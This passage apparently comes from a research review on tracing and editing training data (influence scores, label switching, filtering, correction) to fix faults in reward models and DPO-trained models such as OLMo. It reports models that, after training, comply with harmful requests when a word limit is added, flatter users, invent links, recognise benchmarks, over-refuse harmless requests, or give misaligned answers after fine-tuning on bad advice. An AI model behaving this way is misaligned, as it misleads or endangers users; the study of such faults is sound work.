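Min and colleagues switched the labels of the pairs with the most harmful scores and retrained. In the length experiment, where they had deliberately flipped 6.56% of the labels, they tried switching half that number, the same number, and one and a half times as many. The table shows accuracy on validation pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter or the longer response. The last column averages the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

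| Training labels | Shorter preferred | Longer preferred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% switched | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% switched | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% switched | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Switching labels raised the reward model's accuracy by 14.2 points where annotators preferred the shorter response and lowered it by 6.9 points where they preferred the longer one. The effect of length on the model's scores changed a great deal, but overall accuracy in predicting preferences rose by only 2.2 points and stayed below 50%.

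Min and colleagues also used the concise pairs in the first column to compute the influence scores, so the test favours the method. They report no control with random switches.

When the most labels were switched, the model did better on concise pairs than one trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the switches also corrected errors already in the original data. Some of the switches probably reversed honest preferences for longer answers. The ranking's average precision for the planted errors was only 0.24, so most of the switched labels were probably not planted errors.

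The sycophancy results look better. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs whose chosen response was less sycophantic, but fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on pairs whose chosen response was more sycophantic. Across both groups, it rose from 64.2% to 70.1%, compared with 67.9% for the original labels. However, the two groups contain only 321 pairs in total, so the lead over the original labels is just seven pairs.

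Influence estimates can also guide which data to add. As reinforcement learning changes a language model, its responses drift away from those that the reward model learned to score. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) select some of the new responses based on how uncertain a group of reward models is about them and on their gradient-based influence on the language model's training. They assign new rewards to these responses, train the reward models further and then retrain the language model. They report that this produces a better language model without new human comparisons. This is evidence that influence can be used to find where a reward model needs more data, but the study does not test whether any existing pair did harm.

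### When is switching better than removing?

The best edit depends on how many of the flagged labels are really wrong. Take the earlier example in which 80 pairs support a feature and 20 count against it, and assume that the majority is right. A wrong pair pulls the weight down with strength 0.8, and a right pair pulls it up with strength 0.2. If a share p of the flagged labels is wrong, removing the flagged pairs changes the push by an average of

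0.8p − 0.2(1 − p) = p − 0.2

per pair. Switching a label changes the push by 1 in one direction or the other, so the average is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Removing | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 55% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

When the model assigns 80% probability to the correct label, removing flagged pairs helps if more than 20% of their labels are wrong, while switching the labels helps only if more than half are wrong. Switching beats removal only if more than 80% are wrong. In general, this last threshold equals the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

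Among the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues flagged for length bias, annotators judged 55% of the labels wrong, excluding ties. For a list like that, removing the pairs would move the weight 3.5 times as far in the right direction as flipping their labels. This may explain why Yeh and Li generally got worse results from flipping flagged labels than from removing the pairs.

### Why the most favourable pairs were not the most useful

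Zhang and colleagues removed pairs from both ends of the influence ranking. They first split 5,000 pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued DPO training on each group alone. With the least favourable third, the average margin on held-out pairs fell below zero, so the model came to prefer the rejected responses. With the most favourable third, the held-out loss fell and then rose. The loss fell steadily only with the middle third.

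This seems to conflict with the usual practice of removing only the worst-scored pairs. An influence score estimates the effect of giving one pair slightly more weight, and training on only a third of the data is a far bigger change, so the pairs with the most favourable scores aren't necessarily the best ones to keep. Those pairs also all push the model in roughly the direction of the validation gradient, so their benefits overlap. Heo and colleagues had the same problem when they chose example answers by individual score. Zhang and colleagues instead blame the subjective labels in their validation set.

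The two approaches also conflict less than they seem to, because they test different things. A group of pairs can be poor training data on its own but still useful in a mixture. When Zhang and colleagues varied the cut-offs, they removed equal shares from both ends of each ranking, so those tests can't show how much of the gain would remain if they had removed only the worst pairs.

In their main experiments, they replaced influence with the two substitutes described earlier, the loss difference and the implicit reward margin, which take little compute. They kept the pairs in the middle range of both measures. They trained five models with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred a model's answers after DPO to its answers before.

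| Model | Pairs kept | All pairs | Random choice | Chosen by a reward model | Middle range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 64% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 64% | 61.4% | 61.5% | 64.2% | 67.3% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 64% | 70.5% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Pythia, 1.4B | 52% | 65.9% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| Pythia, 410M | 56% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 81.5% | 86.1% |

The middle range beat a random selection of the same size by 6 to 11 points, which is much stronger evidence than a comparison with the full data alone. Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs, which may have helped somewhat. Their headline gain of 13.58% over the full data appears to be relative, since the 11.42% they report for Llama 3.1 corresponds to a rise from 77.8% to 86.6% across four benchmarks.

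The results support the substitutes more directly than they support influence. The team selected pairs by gradient similarity, which they call exact influence, only on the smallest model. This gave a win rate of 85.4%, close to the 86.1% from the substitutes.

They also found that the best pairs depend on the model. The pairs selected for two Pythia models overlapped more than those selected for models from different families, though low overlap could partly reflect noise in the scores. Training one model on the pairs selected for another would be a more direct test.

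Zhang and colleagues also repeated the selection after flipping 10 to 40% of the validation labels. Performance fell as the errors increased, but it often stayed better than when training on all the pairs. They argue that pairs in the middle range are less sensitive to errors in the validation set. A simpler reason is that the implicit reward margin uses no validation labels, so half of the selection rule was unaffected. Random flips also mostly weaken the validation signal without reversing it, so the test doesn't show that the method works when the validation labels share a bias.

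### Tracing a real fault in OLMo 2

The clearest success with preference pairs is Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), in which Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a fault in OLMo 2 that nobody had introduced deliberately. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. OLMo 2 is a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions.

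Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the prompt included "no more than 50 words". Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the 378,000 DPO pairs in three steps:

1. For 150 prompts that showed the fault, they subtracted the model's average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, and averaged the results into one direction.
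2. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one.
3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine between the two.

In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the responses, and the one with the highest grade became the chosen response.

Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data, repeated the DPO stage and measured harmful responses to 120 real prompts of the same form.

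| Edit | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs (8%) | 63% |
| Switch the labels of the same 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from four of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

When 30,000 pairs were removed, this activation-based ranking did better than random removal, an AI judge that rated toxicity, and the gradient method LESS. The judge and LESS did better than the ranking when the smallest number of pairs was removed. Applying the activation method to the whole dataset cost about $30, while LESS cost $320 and the judge cost $500.

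According to Epifano's summary of the full paper, switching labels worked better than removing pairs at 30,000 pairs, but not at the two smaller sizes. This is hard to explain, because switching should do best where almost every flagged label is wrong, which is most likely at the very top of the ranking. Variation between training runs may be the cause.

Removing the flagged pairs and switching their labels each made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, and switching also slightly lowered its score on mathematics problems. Some of the "wrong" labels are a matter of opinion. In one of the five top-ranked pairs, the request is for a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the request is for a sarcastic review of a children's programme, and the preferred response is a refusal. Refusal is the preferred response in some pairs and compliance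 in others, so removing pairs of one kind makes the other kind dominate.

The 84% figure is weaker evidence about individual pairs, because excluding four of the 20 models removes about 37% of the data, or 140,000 pairs, if all the models contributed equally. Four ranking methods each picked a different set of four models, and 84% seems to be the best of the four results. The result still shows that it is useful to record which model wrote each response.

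### Predicting and editing what Dolci teaches

Dolci, the preference dataset behind the later OLMo 3 models, has about 260,000 pairs, according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026). In the accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tried to predict the effect of these pairs before training. They extracted features from a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, grouped related features, and measured which groups were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. These differences accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group changed after DPO, and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt.

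A method can predict a change accurately without identifying its cause. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), predicted from the DPO data alone how the values of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model would change, with a rank correlation of 0.741. But most of the change came from the model refusing less often, so they concluded that their method was probably detecting refusals rather than values.

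Bhalla and colleagues did retrain their models. DPO had made them more willing to answer harmful requests, and the team compared several remedies. One was to remove the pairs responsible. Another was reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted feature from the reward during training:

new reward = reward − λ × (feature score).

Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Removing pairs can at best prevent the model from learning something, while reward shaping with a larger λ can push the model further than the data would.

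Four narrower faults were harder to fix. After DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions, invented links on sensitive topics, wrote questionable fan fiction more often, and more often recognised which benchmark a question came from. The best remedy reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the links. Removing the fan-fiction pairs by text search did not stop DPO from increasing the questionable fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues then found many more similar stories in the data for the earlier supervised stage.

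Edits can also affect more than their target. When the team tried to suppress one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as tables and emojis, usually declined too. The same might happen in a reward model. If annotators who like long answers also like lists, removing the pairs that favour length will also weaken its preference for lists.

### When filtering does no better than chance

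The strongest evidence against filtering comes from supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee trained an early version of OLMo 3 with LoRA on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning towards liberal answers, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with an AI judge, EK-FAC and activation-based methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

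For six of the seven behaviours, this generally did no better than removing random examples. The exception was refusing harmful requests.

To check that the rankings could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then removed 6,000 examples with each method.

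| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The rankings can work when a fault has a distinct source. But in the first rows, randomly removing half of the bad examples, along with half of the ordinary conversations, reduced the misaligned answers by only a quarter, which shows how redundant the bad examples were.

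For the other behaviours, Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that fine-tuning mostly brings out tendencies the model already has. Its earlier training included mathematics, code and examples of instruction-following. When they fine-tuned it on coding problems alone, every behaviour except refusal appeared, though some were weaker. Adding back the examples that ranked highest for refusal restored refusal.

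Removing 10% of the data did not make the model use phrases like "your feelings are valid" less, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contain such a phrase. This failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI judge may not have removed those examples. The judge's published prompt included an instruction to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference. The test on bold text is more convincing because Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data. The retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

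### Correcting answers instead of deleting them

Epifano compared deleting bad examples with correcting them, using the equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary conversations described earlier. Epifano chose some of the bad examples at random, then either deleted them or had another model write a correct answer to the same question. The table shows how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers, averaged over three seeds. With no edits, the rate was 28.5%.

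| Share of bad examples edited | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but correction was clearly better than deletion at 25% and 50%. The corrected examples must have taught the model something, because the share of bad examples left in the data can't explain the difference. After Epifano deleted half of the bad examples, 33% of the training data was still bad advice. After Epifano corrected a quarter of them instead, the share was higher, at 37.5%, yet the model gave fewer misaligned answers.

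Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping the bad advice did not help, and the rate was 29.6%. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding as many correct answers to new medical questions gave a rate of 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. So part of the benefit of correction comes from adding good medical answers of any kind. The rest seems to come from correcting the answers to the same questions, although the difference between correcting answers and replacing them with answers to new questions was statistically clear in only one of two sets of runs.

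Correcting examples also worked better than deleting them on a second model and with bad financial advice. Epifano cites a similar result by Engels and Nanda (2026), who studied three traits in a version of Google's Gemini. Two of the traits disappeared when another model's answers replaced the original ones for a small set of prompts, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect on either trait.

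Switching the label is the closest equivalent to a correction for preference pairs. Deleting a mislabelled pair only stops it from training the reward model in the wrong direction, while switching its label also trains the model in the right one. But switching only works if the rejected response is actually better. If both responses are wrong, neither label will teach the reward model to recognise a good answer, and someone would have to write a new chosen response. None of these studies tested writing new responses for preference pairs.

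### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement may arise because editing the data of one training stage can undo what that stage added, but not what the model had already learned. Bhalla and colleagues could bring the use of bold text back close to its level before DPO, because DPO had increased it. Rosser and Lee could not reduce it by editing the supervised data, probably because the model had learned it earlier. Reward models also start from trained language models. If a reward model gives confident prose higher scores because of that earlier training, removing preference pairs may not eliminate the effect.

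Redundancy is another likely reason. When thousands of examples push the model the same way, deleting a quarter of them leaves plenty with the same effect. Corrections and switched labels push against the examples that remain, which fits Epifano's results and the advantage of switching in OLMo 2. Redundancy would also explain why Xiao and Aranguri's ranking had to cover 30,000 pairs to produce its largest effect, and why their result is little help in judging whether a handful of pairs matters.

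Removal may also work better on preference pairs than on example answers, because pairs can directly contradict each other. In OLMo 2's data, some pairs reward refusal and others reward compliance, so removing pairs of one kind gives the other kind more influence. Example answers include no rejected response, and the remaining data may contain nothing that discourages a habit such as bold text.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias looked for a change in average accuracy, which a narrow fault barely affects, while Xiao and Aranguri tested the exact kind of prompt that triggered the fault.

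Most of the clear successes on data that nobody had deliberately corrupted involve the refusal of harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri reduced a fault in this behaviour, reward shaping repaired it on Dolci, and it was the only one of seven faults that Rosser and Lee could filter out. Refusals are easy to recognise, and a preference pair often contrasts one with an answer that complies. Biases towards length or flattery are spread over many ordinary comparisons, so editing flagged pairs may work less well for them.
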